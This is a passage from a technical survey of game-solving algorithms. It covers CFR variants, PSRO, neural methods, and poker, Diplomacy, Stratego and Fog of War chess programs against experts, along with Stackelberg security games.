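The last two parts helped mainly on the four training games. A simpler program without them did worse on those games but was about a quarter less exploitable on the others. The language model had fitted part of its algorithm to the training games, which only tests on other games could reveal.

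The second row concerns negative regret totals, which CFR+ resets to zero. At round 100, the simpler program keeps only 39% of a negative total but 99.9% of a positive one.

These comparisons have no sampling noise, because the programs are deterministic and search the whole game tree. Their weakness is the choice of games and stopping point. Three of the five families of games appeared in both the training and the test set, and no game had more than 350,000 information sets. Every run lasted 1,000 rounds, so a rule that ignores the first 500 may suit that length and do badly at others. Li and colleagues also report only one run of AlphaEvolve and prove no convergence guarantee.

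*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measured the exploitability of programs that had been evolved without it as a goal. On Leduc poker, the evolved search rule was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than a standard tree-search rule with 1,000. But evolved methods for guessing the opponent's cards from her moves could backfire, because a worst-case opponent can choose moves that mislead them.

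*The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) trained a system to pick a starting point and to switch between solvers during a run. On new games, it reduced the area under the curve of exploitability over time by 26.5% to 43.8% compared with a fixed solver. Fast early progress reduces this area, so the reduction doesn't by itself show that the final strategies were better.

Unlike a score on test games, the guarantee that Li and Li obtained with OpenAI's Codex for their approximate equilibrium algorithm holds for every two-player game. They write down the inequalities that each step of an algorithm ensures, treat every payoff in them as an unknown number, and compute the largest gain from deviating that the inequalities allow. The size of this calculation doesn't depend on how many actions the players have, so the result covers games of any size. It doesn't measure performance on typical games,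 where the algorithm may do much better.

### Simple neural methods against specialised ones

The simplest way to train a neural network for a large game is a *policy-gradient* method, which directly raises the probability of actions that led to better results. Researchers long believed that such methods fail in games with hidden information, because two copies playing each other can cycle as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Instead, they developed neural versions of CFR and of two other game-theoretic algorithms:

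- **Fictitious play:** in each round, a player finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies.
- **Double oracle:** a player finds a best response to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far.

In 2023 Samuel Sokota and colleagues found that a policy-gradient method called magnetic mirror descent could compete with CFR. Each update balances raising the average payoff against staying close to a reference strategy, such as uniform randomisation, and not changing too much at once. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that standard methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) have similar components. They suspected that earlier comparisons had tuned PPO badly.

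Earlier comparisons also measured performance poorly. Some used Leduc poker, where a network repeatedly meets the same few situations and has to learn nearly exact probabilities, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Others used matches between programs in large games, but these may not produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

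Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five larger games, each with between 6 and 27 million information sets. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each calculation uses the sequence form and takes 30 to 90 seconds.

They tested seven methods. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 processor hours in total. The new seeds matter because the top settings out of 50 score well partly by luck, and a rerun removes that advantage.

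The three policy-gradient methods performed best and were about equally good. R-NaD, the method behind a program that plays the board game Stratego, and the neural versions of fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. The double-oracle method was mostly uncompetitive, and the CFR-based one was uncompetitive in all five games.

This is good evidence that PPO should be treated as a serious competitor in such comparisons, but weaker evidence that the specialised methods are inferior. Four of the five games resemble each other, and only one method represented each family, although dozens of variants exist. Each run stopped after 10 million steps, and early tests suggested that all the methods were still improving at that point. The researchers expected this result and tuned the methods themselves, which is why they published every run. None of the seven methods looks ahead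 during play, so the comparison doesn't cover poker programs that do.

### Games with continuous actions

Some games have infinitely many actions, such as *Colonel Blotto*, in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. The result on each battlefield depends on how much both players assigned to it. Good play requires randomising over many very different allocations, but a simple neural network tends to produce only a few.

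*DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) represents each player's strategy with a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an output in small steps. Many image generators use this kind of network. In each round, the program draws actions from a player's current model and estimates their payoffs against the opponent. It then trains the next model on these actions, weighting an action with payoff $u$ by $e^{u/\eta}$. The constant $\eta$ controls the size of the update, and an action whose payoff is $\eta$ higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The program also reuses old actions, correcting for how likely the current model is to choose them.

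The *Nash gap* is the total that both players could gain by switching to best responses. Against the strongest of three rival methods, DiffNash reduced it by 35.6% in a game where guards protect a forest from illegal loggers, and by 24.7% in Blotto. These figures match a comparison of total gaps over all settings, so settings with large gaps count for more. The individual Blotto results are more mixed:

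| Battlefields and version | DeepFP | Neural OMD | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, symmetric | 6.85 | 6.81 | **0.92** | 0.94 |
| 6, radial | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.04 | **0.50** |
| 10, symmetric | 9.53 | 7.23 | **1.51** | 1.72 |
| 10, radial | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.45 | **0.53** |

DiffFP also uses diffusion models and was slightly ahead in both symmetric versions, but the difference is within the uncertainty from five random seeds. In the forest game, DiffNash had the smallest gap in all six settings, with a lead of 7% to 63% over the best rival.

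Nobody can calculate these gaps exactly, because finding a best response requires searching a continuous space with up to 10 dimensions. Wang and colleagues estimated them with a search that keeps the best candidates and randomly perturbs them. If the search misses the best response, the reported gap is too small, and the error may be larger for some methods than for others.

### Estimating a game from simulation

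A program can calculate the payoffs in all these benchmarks from their rules. For a video game or a stock market with automated traders, there may be only a simulator, which takes everyone's strategies and returns a random result. *Stochastic search methods for Nash equilibrium approximation in simulation-based games* (Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) defines a *simulation-based game* as one whose payoffs come from a simulator rather than a formula or table.

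In *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, researchers study such games by choosing a few strategies, simulating every combination of them many times, and putting the average results in a payoff table. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey by Michael Wellman, Karl Tuyls and Amy Greenwald, calls this table the *empirical game*. Researchers can then analyse it with any solver for ordinary games. The simulator can be as detailed as they like, but the results cover only the strategies they chose.

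*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, add new strategies automatically. The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the payoffs for every pair of strategies found so far.
2. Solve this small game.
3. Train a best response to each player's solution, usually by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new strategies to the set.

#### One round in Kuhn poker

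Suppose Alice and Bob each start with two strategies for Kuhn poker. Alice always bets with the King and checks with the Queen, and she folds if she checks and Bob bets. "Honest" Alice checks with the Jack, and "bluffing" Alice bets with it. Bob always calls a bet with the King and folds to one with the Jack, and after a check he bets only with the King. "Cautious" Bob folds to a bet with the Queen, and "curious" Bob calls. With enough simulated hands, Alice's average payoffs approach these:

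| | Cautious Bob | Curious Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest Alice** | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Bluffing Alice** | 1/6 | −1/6 |

In the equilibrium of this small game, Alice bluffs one time in three and Bob is curious one time in three. Alice wins 1/18 per hand on average, whereas in the full game she loses 1/18 under optimal play.

In the third step, Bob gains by bluffing. Suppose he has the Jack and Alice checks. She must have the Queen, because she always bets with the King, and she will fold if he bets. By betting, he wins 1 instead of losing 1. This deal comes up one time in six, so the bluff earns him an extra 1/3 per hand on average. Alice has no better strategy against Bob's current mixture, so only Bob adds a strategy.

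When cautious Bob adds this bluff, honest Alice loses 1/3 per hand and bluffing Alice loses 1/6. The enlarged game has an equilibrium in which Bob always uses his new strategy, Alice always bluffs with the Jack, and she loses 1/6 per hand. In the next round, Alice's best response is to check with the Queen and the King, then call if Bob bets. The estimated value of the game, which was too high before, is now too low, and further rounds bring it to −1/18.

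#### Noise and missing strategies

The first small game shows why an equilibrium among a few strategies can be misleading. Neither player could gain by switching strategies within the small game, but Bob could gain 1/3 per hand in the real game by bluffing. If training had failed to find this bluff, the loop would have stopped and the result would have looked like an equilibrium of the real game.

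Random variation adds a second error. When Alice bluffs against curious Bob, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so estimating the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 hands. The number of strategy pairs to simulate grows with the square of the number of strategies. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2δ-equilibrium among the chosen strategies. More simulation makes δ smaller but doesn't reveal missing strategies.

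In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game if it always finds exact best responses and solves the small game for a Nash equilibrium, because there are only finitely many strategies to add. But in 2024 Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this can take exponentially many rounds.

Li and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the second step, which doesn't have to use a Nash equilibrium. They calculated payoffs and best responses exactly, to remove noise from the comparison. After 100 rounds, the evolved method had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games, and so did a simpler version derived from it. In practice, each round also involves training a new network, which calculating exact best responses avoids. The amount of training needed may help explain why Rudolph and colleagues found PSRO so weak with a limit of 10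 million steps.

### Using equilibria to compare auction designs

Researchers can also use computed equilibria to answer economic questions. The main search engines settled on the *weighted generalised second-price auction* to sell ranked advertising slots. It ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click on their ad, and each pays the lowest bid that would keep their position. Theory had not fully explained why search engines preferred this design.

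David Thompson and Kevin Leyton-Brown generated random auctions, wrote each as an action graph, and computed its Nash equilibria. They compared three auction designs under seven models of what advertisers value. The weighted design consistently showed the best ads, measured by total value or expected clicks. This held on average even in models where theorists had found bad worst cases. Revenue varied widely, and which design earned more depended on the model and which equilibrium the bidders played.

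The study could isolate the effect of the rules because the same simulated advertisers could face each design. However, it assumed that advertisers know each other's values and play an equilibrium. The results on ad quality held across many models, which makes them more convincing than results from a single model. The revenue results don't support a clear recommendation.

### Rating AI models by equilibrium

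Researchers can also use an empirical game to compare AI systems. The actions are the systems, and the payoffs come from matches between them. The simplest rating is a system's average result, but this depends on which other systems are in the pool. Suppose three programs beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. All three average 0. If someone enters a second copy of the scissors program, the rock program's average rises to 1/3 and the paper program's falls to −1/3, although no program has changed.

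In 2018 David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to fix this. It finds an equilibrium of the game between systems and rates each system by its average result against that equilibrium mixture. In the example, the two scissors programs share a third of the weight, so every rating stays at 0. In 2025 Siqi Liu and colleagues used a similar idea for language models, because ratings based on users' votes can shift when many users submit nearly identical prompts.

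Equilibrium ratings can be sensitive to noise. Suppose model A beats model B in 51% of matches, and model C beats A in 40% of matches and B in 10%. The equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and C's rating is −0.2. If a small sample instead shows B beating A 51% of the time, all the weight moves to B and C's rating falls to −0.8. Telling a 51% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 matches.

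Training adds another source of randomness, because the same algorithm can produce a strong or a weak player depending on its random seed. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains each algorithm with several seeds, plays the trained players against each other, and resamples the seeds many times to see how much each statistic varies. In tests on negotiation games, adding search during play generally improved an algorithm's results.

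Ratings of this kind measure strength only against opponents in the pool. A program that beats every other system in the pool gets the top rating, even if an untested strategy would beat it every time.

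## Matches against expert human players

The benchmark games in the previous section are small enough for a computer to calculate exact exploitability. Most games that people play for money or titles are far larger, so researchers have tested their programs against experts instead. In limit hold'em, however, researchers could measure how far a strategy was from equilibrium without a match.

### Limit hold'em

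In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and every bet has a fixed size. Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015) that they had essentially solved this game, which by their count has $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ states and $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same loses nothing and reduces the number of information sets to $1.4 \times 10^{13}$.

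They ran CFR+ on 200 computers for 68.5 days without merging any more hands. The compressed data filled 10.9 terabytes of disk. To save space, they used the last strategy instead of storing an average. No theorem guaranteed that this strategy would be good, but they could check it directly.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A perfect opponent would win only 0.986 mbb per hand on average against the final strategy. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, that opponent would play about 61 million hands. Luck makes results vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, or 0.64 mbb when averaged over that many hands. To show with 95% confidence that the strategy was imperfect, the opponent would have to be ahead by about 1.05 mbb per hand,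 which is more than it would win on average. For this reason, the researchers called the game "essentially" solved.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In the version researchers usually study, this raises the number of decision points to about $10^{161}$. Nobody can store a strategy for the whole game, let alone compute a best response to one.

### Removing luck from the results

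A match between a program and people lasts only thousands of hands, so luck can easily hide a difference in skill. One remedy is to deal every hand twice with the cards swapped, so that two human teammates each play one side of the deal against the program. Another is to estimate how much of each player's result came from luck and subtract it.

Suppose a program plays Alice's side of Kuhn poker. If both players play optimally, the Jack is worth −1 to her on average, the Queen −1/3 and the King 7/6, which average −1/18. The luck of a deal is the value of her card minus this average, and we subtract it from her score. If she wins 2 with the King, her corrected score is $2 - (7/6 + 1/18) = 7/9$. If she loses 1 with the Jack, it is −1/18, because −1 is the Jack's average result. The corrections average zero over all possible deals whatever values we give the cards, so they don't change her expected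 score. Good values remove a lot of the noise, but bad ones can even add some.

We can also use the fact that Bob can't see Alice's card. Suppose Alice bets and Bob calls with the Queen. Alice's optimal strategy bets with the King three times as often as with the Jack, and Bob would have called either way. We can therefore score the hand as the average over the cards she might have held, $(3 \times 2 - 2)/4 = 1$, instead of as 2 or −2. This requires knowing Alice's strategy, which is possible when she is a program.

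AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) combines both ideas and also corrects for the program's own random choices. The paper that introduced it, *AIVAT* (2016), proved that it leaves the expected score unchanged and reported that it cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction of 68% over a million hands of no-limit hold'em.

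### DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em within a few weeks of each other, by different methods.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues) re-solves the game from the current point at each decision instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. To do this, it keeps a probability for every hand it could hold and a value for every hand its opponent could hold. For speed, it considers only a few bet sizes and looks a limited distance ahead, using a neural network to estimate the values at that limit. Each re-solve covers about ten million decision points and takes one graphics card a few seconds. The researchers trained the main networks in advance by solving about 11 million randomly generated poker situations.

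In late 2016, the International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals to play DeepStack online. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands in four weeks and offered prizes to the best three. DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, more than four standard errors above zero. The AIVAT estimate was 486 mbb per hand, more than twenty standard errors above zero. DeepStack beat all eleven players who finished their 3,000 hands, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

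The size of the win suggests that the opposition was uneven. Poker players usually consider 100 mbb per hand an immense win rate, and most of the 33 players had little to gain by playing carefully. The researchers also tested DeepStack against *local best response*, a program that knows its opponent's strategy and picks bets that would do well if no more betting followed. Its winnings give a lower limit on the opponent's exploitability. It won more than 3,000 mbb per hand against four programs that relied on abstraction, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750. It lost to DeepStack, but a cleverer attacker might win, so the test gives no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

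*Libratus*, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, faced stronger opponents. *DeepStack* (2017) describes the four players Libratus faced as specialists in the two-player game. Libratus used abstraction to compute a blueprint strategy on a supercomputer, then played the first two betting rounds from it. From the third round on, it solved the remaining subgame in much finer detail, including the exact sizes of its opponents' bets. Each night it computed responses to some of the bet sizes that its opponents had used most and that the blueprint lacked.

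In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. They split a \$200,000 prize pool according to their results and compared notes on the program's possible weaknesses. Deals were mirrored between pairs of players. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, and each of the four lost individually. If we treat the hands as independent, the p-value is 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb. The result is stronger evidence than DeepStack's larger margin because the professionals had time and a financial incentive to find flaws. However, the program changed during the match.

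### Pluribus and six-player poker

Both programs could rely on the theory of two-player zero-sum games, in which an equilibrium strategy never loses on average, apart from any disadvantage of position. With six players, an equilibrium strategy can lose on average, and regret minimisation is no longer guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm built *Pluribus* (2019) for this game anyway. It computed an abstract blueprint by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about \$144 to rent. During play, it used the blueprint for most of the first betting round and searched a few moves ahead after that. Where the search stopped looking ahead, it let every player choose among four ways of continuing, either the blueprint or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. The search therefore rated a plan poorly if it worked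 only against opponents who stuck to the blueprint. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of thirteen. After AIVAT adjustment, it won an average of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25 mbb. The one-sided p-value was 0.028, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.055, just above the usual threshold. In a second test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15 mbb.

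Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus lost chips over its 10,000 hands against five professionals. The conclusion that it was winning depends on AIVAT's correction for luck, so it matters whether anyone can abuse that correction.

The corrections can mislead if the values are chosen after seeing the hands. They average zero over all possible deals, but need not do so over the deals that occurred. Suppose Alice got the King in 40% of her Kuhn poker hands. If we value the King at −300 and the other cards at 0, the corrections add 20 per hand to her score. Kim and Sandholm did something similar to the published Pluribus hands, tuning the values directly on the data. In one version, all fourteen players, including Pluribus, won more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because poker players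 win only what others lose. In another, they obtained overwhelmingly significant results both that every player was a winner and that every player was a loser.

Pluribus's original evaluation didn't do this, and they stress that its results were correct. They advise fixing the values before looking at the match data. They also found that giving less weight to hands whose estimated values are uncertain could cut the number of hands needed by up to 43%, at the risk of some bias.

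### Cicero and human conventions

Players in *Diplomacy* have to cooperate as well as compete, because a player who can't win allies usually loses. Seven powers fight for control of Europe. Each turn, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no promise is binding.

In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program to play Diplomacy without negotiation, using only self-play. It was superhuman in the two-player version. In the seven-player version, it did badly against six programs trained on human games, and one of those programs did badly against six copies of it. Each group had its own conventions about whom to support and when, as drivers in different countries keep to different sides of the road. A program can't learn which conventions other players follow just by computing an equilibrium.

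*Cicero*, which Bakhtin and other researchers at Meta published in 2022, therefore learned from people. They trained a language model on about 40,000 online games that contained nearly 13 million messages. During play, Cicero predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation, then improves the predictions by planning. The planning gives an action $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda},$$

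where $\tau(a)$ is how often a person would choose it, $u(a)$ is its estimated value, and $\lambda$ sets how closely play stays to human habits. Suppose people betray an ally 10% of the time in some position, and betrayal is worth 0.1 more than loyalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives a 23% chance of betrayal. With $\lambda = 0.02$, it gives 94%. Cicero then writes messages that match the moves it plans for itself and its partners, and discards messages that look nonsensical or harmful to its plans.

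Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Forty games is a small sample for a seven-player game, and league members varied in strength. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so the games were a fair test of whether Cicero could cooperate with people but a weak test of how it would do against someone trying to exploit it.

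### Games with far more hidden information

Two-player hold'em is convenient because a computer can list every pair of hands the players might have. The table compares it with other games. The first column counts the possibilities for what one player can't see, and the second counts those consistent with the players' shared knowledge.

| Game | For one player | From shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
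| Kuhn poker | 2 | 6 |
| Two-player hold'em | 1,225 | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | often $10^6$, up to $10^9$ or more | up to $10^{18}$ or more |
| Stratego, at the start | $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ | $2 \times 10^{66}$ |

The search methods that worked in poker need the second number to be small.

#### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Pieces reveal their ranks only when they fight. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned from scratch by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself. Its training rule, R-NaD, penalises moves that stray too far from a reference strategy. Once play settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference. The trained network picked its moves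 with only small adjustments and no search.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online games site in April 2022, matching the 84% win rate that Gizmodo reported. The 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 93%. These results placed it third on the site's all-time ranking, but it had not played a match against the world's best player.

#### Obscuro

Fog of War chess differs from ordinary chess mainly in that players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and the game ends when someone captures a king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents *Obscuro*, a program that plays it.

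Obscuro computes almost nothing in advance and relies on search. Throughout the game, it keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. On each turn it does the following:

1. It samples a few hundred of these positions and combines them with the game tree left over from its previous move.
2. It drops positions that are relevant only through long chains of reasoning about what each side knows the other knows.
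3. It solves the resulting game with a predictive version of CFR+ while adding new branches where the current strategies lead. An ordinary chess engine, Stockfish, estimates the value of new positions.
4. When time runs out, it picks at random among at most three moves, and only if its calculations suggest that randomising is safe.

The second step can remove something that matters, so this search is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm tested each part by switching it off. Of the changes to the search, the restriction on randomising helped most, and the full program scored 70% against a version that randomised freely. Although the restriction helped against that version, it could make the program more predictable to an opponent who knows it well.

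Obscuro first played 117 games of Fog of War chess against people of varying strength. Of these, 17 were excluded for reasons such as a player disconnecting or losing on purpose, and Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100. It then played 20 games against the top-ranked player on chess.com, ten on each of two days, which gave the player a night to study the first ten. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result at least this uneven would be 0.0118. The 95% confidence interval for Obscuro's chance of winning a game runs from about 56% to 94%. All games were fast, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, because few people play slow games of Fog of War chess. The program ran on consumer hardware.

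#### Ataraxos

Search was still missing in Stratego until Ataraxos, by Samuel Sokota, Gabriele Farina and colleagues, made it work. Farina, senior author of the *Nature* paper on Ataraxos, described the game's hidden information to Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, as "an explosion of possible universes" that poker methods could not handle.

The program learned its basic strategy with a policy-gradient method from 163 million games against itself, about 1/34 as many as DeepNash used. To keep the two sides' strategies from cycling, the researchers allowed large changes in strategy early in training and only small ones later. They then trained a second network, the *belief model*, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how those pieces had moved. Before each move, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves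 in each, and uses the results to choose a move, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). The number of samples can stay modest however many arrangements are possible, but the quality of the search depends on how accurate the belief model's guesses are.

Training Ataraxos was cheap because the researchers wrote a Stratego simulator that runs millions of moves per second on graphics cards. The main network trained on 16 cards for a week, and the belief model on four cards for four days. Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l'IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) puts the total computing cost below \$8,000. DeepNash used 1,024 specialised chips for two to three months, a run that the Ataraxos team estimates would have cost between \$3 million and \$4.5 million in 2025.

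Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would happen about once in 1,900 matches. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* explains that top human players normally beat each other by small margins because they have to take risks to win. Niemeijer had an advantage that Libratus's opponents lacked, because he knew that the program's strategy was fixed and that any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped write the DeepNash paper, considered this a large handicap for the program.

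### Weaknesses that matches missed

Go programs had beaten the best human players for years before anyone found a serious flaw in them. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. The attacker was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. But people could copy its method, and in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

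A program that learns from self-play mostly sees positions that its own copies would reach, and KataGo's copies rarely built such rings. Go has no hidden information, so this flaw had nothing to do with bluffing or predictability. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes how a way of playing can defeat a strong program but lose to a relative newcomer.

Nim shows how large such gaps can be, because its correct moves are known exactly. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 matches, for example, are written 01, 10 and 11, so the player to move loses. The rule is simple, but it depends on every heap at once, and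 adding or removing one match can change which player wins. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026) describes research that found learning from patterns was not enough to master Nim.

These results limit what a win can establish. Ataraxos's match shows that it is stronger than Niemeijer under the match conditions, and probably stronger than anyone else who plays in a similar way. The match doesn't give an upper bound on Ataraxos's exploitability, because a best response to it might look nothing like expert play. A loss is equally hard to interpret. Zhang and Sandholm note that in Fog of War chess even a perfect player should sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random, because a queen may attack the king unseen in the first few moves.

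Matches, however, test the actual program, with its approximations, software bugs and limited thinking time, whereas a convergence proof describes an idealised algorithm. DeepStack's guarantee depends on the error of its networks, Obscuro's search drops positions that might matter, and Pluribus and Cicero had no equilibrium guarantee. Exploitability also assumes an opponent who knows the program's strategy exactly, which no human opponent does. Matches are therefore better evidence than proofs or exploitability figures of whether a program will beat current human players.

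A match reveals more about a program's weaknesses when the opponents can search harder for them. Libratus's opponents had 20 days to search, while Niemeijer had only 20 games. The program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo practiced for far longer than any person could play, and it could query a copy of KataGo freely. Training an attacker like this is the closest available substitute for computing a best response in a very large game, and researchers can repeat it after fixing a flaw. When Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of defending Go programs in 2024, including training them on the losing positions, new attackers beat all three.

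## Security patrols, auctions and other fielded uses

A police force patrols the same airport every day, so anyone planning an attack can watch for weeks before acting. Researchers therefore compute a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the police commit to a patrol strategy first and the attacker responds.

### Why committing first can pay

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, illustrate the advantage with this game, in which Alice picks the row:

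| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, Alice should choose Up, which gives her 1 more than Down whatever Bob does. Bob then chooses Left, and Alice gets 2. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium. If Alice can commit to Down before Bob chooses, he chooses Right and she gets 3. She does even better by committing to play Down 51% of the time. Bob then averages 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he still chooses Right, and Alice averages 3.49.

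At exactly 50% Bob is indifferent. The usual definition, *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that he breaks ties in Alice's favour, which gives her 3.5. If he chose Left instead, she would average 1.5, less than she gets in the Nash equilibrium. According to *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018), a leader who wrongly counts on favourable tie-breaking can lose an arbitrarily large amount. A leader can often avoid this by moving slightly away from the tie, as Alice does with 51%.

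If the follower breaks ties in her favor, a leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to her equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, commitment gives her no advantage, by the minimax theorem.

### Computing the best commitment

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a method that solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions. The program for action $t$ finds Alice's best mixed strategy $x$ among those that make $t$ a best reply for Bob:

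$$\max_x \sum_a x_a\,u_A(a,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_a\,\big[u_B(a,t)-u_B(a,t')\big]\ge 0\ \text{ for every } t'.$$

Alice then uses the best answer. In the game above, the program for Left gives her 2 and the program for Right gives 3.5. The method takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete.

Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged these programs into one, whose unknowns are the probabilities of each pair of actions. It is the linear program for the correlated equilibrium that is best for Alice, without her incentive constraints. Removing constraints cannot lower the maximum, so Alice does at least as well by committing as in any correlated equilibrium.

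The problem becomes NP-hard when the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower she will face, such as an organised group or a lone amateur. Each type may reply differently, so the method needs a linear program for every combination of replies. With ten types and eight targets, that is more than a billion programs. Security software has instead used integer programming, which can take exponential time but was fast enough for an airport's daily schedule.

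### Security games and coverage probabilities

In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender has fewer patrols than targets, and an attacker picks one target. Each player's payoff depends only on which target is attacked and whether a patrol is guarding it, so each target has four payoffs, two per player. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, used this structure to represent the game compactly. With 10 patrols and 100 targets, 400 payoffs describe the game. As in the resource-graph version of this example, the defender's strategy reduces to 100 *coverage probabilities*, one per target.

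Suppose one patrol protects two airport terminals, with the defender's payoff first:

| Attacked terminal | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, −10 | −20, 30 |
| **B** | 5, −10 | −5, 10 |

If the patrol guards A with probability $c$ and B otherwise, the attacker averages $30 - 40c$ at A and $20c - 10$ at B. The two averages are equal at $c = 2/3$, where the defender averages −1.67 if he attacks B and −3.33 if he attacks A. She should therefore guard A slightly more than two thirds of the time, so that he strictly prefers B. She would average −7.5 if she chose a terminal by a fair coin, because he would attack A, and −5 if she always guarded A, because he would attack B.

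For larger games, one of Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithms adds coverage to the target most attractive to the attacker until the next one is equally attractive, then adds coverage to both, and so on until the patrols run out. Here it puts half a patrol on A, which lowers the attacker's average payoff there from 30 to 10, the same as at an unguarded B. It then splits the other half, with 1/6 going to A and 1/3 to B, so that the two averages stay equal as they fall. This method requires that guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

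Their more general algorithm drops that requirement. On random games with 20 targets and five patrols, it took 0.002 seconds on average, while an older solver that listed all 15,504 deployments took 4.68 minutes.

### Turning probabilities back into schedules

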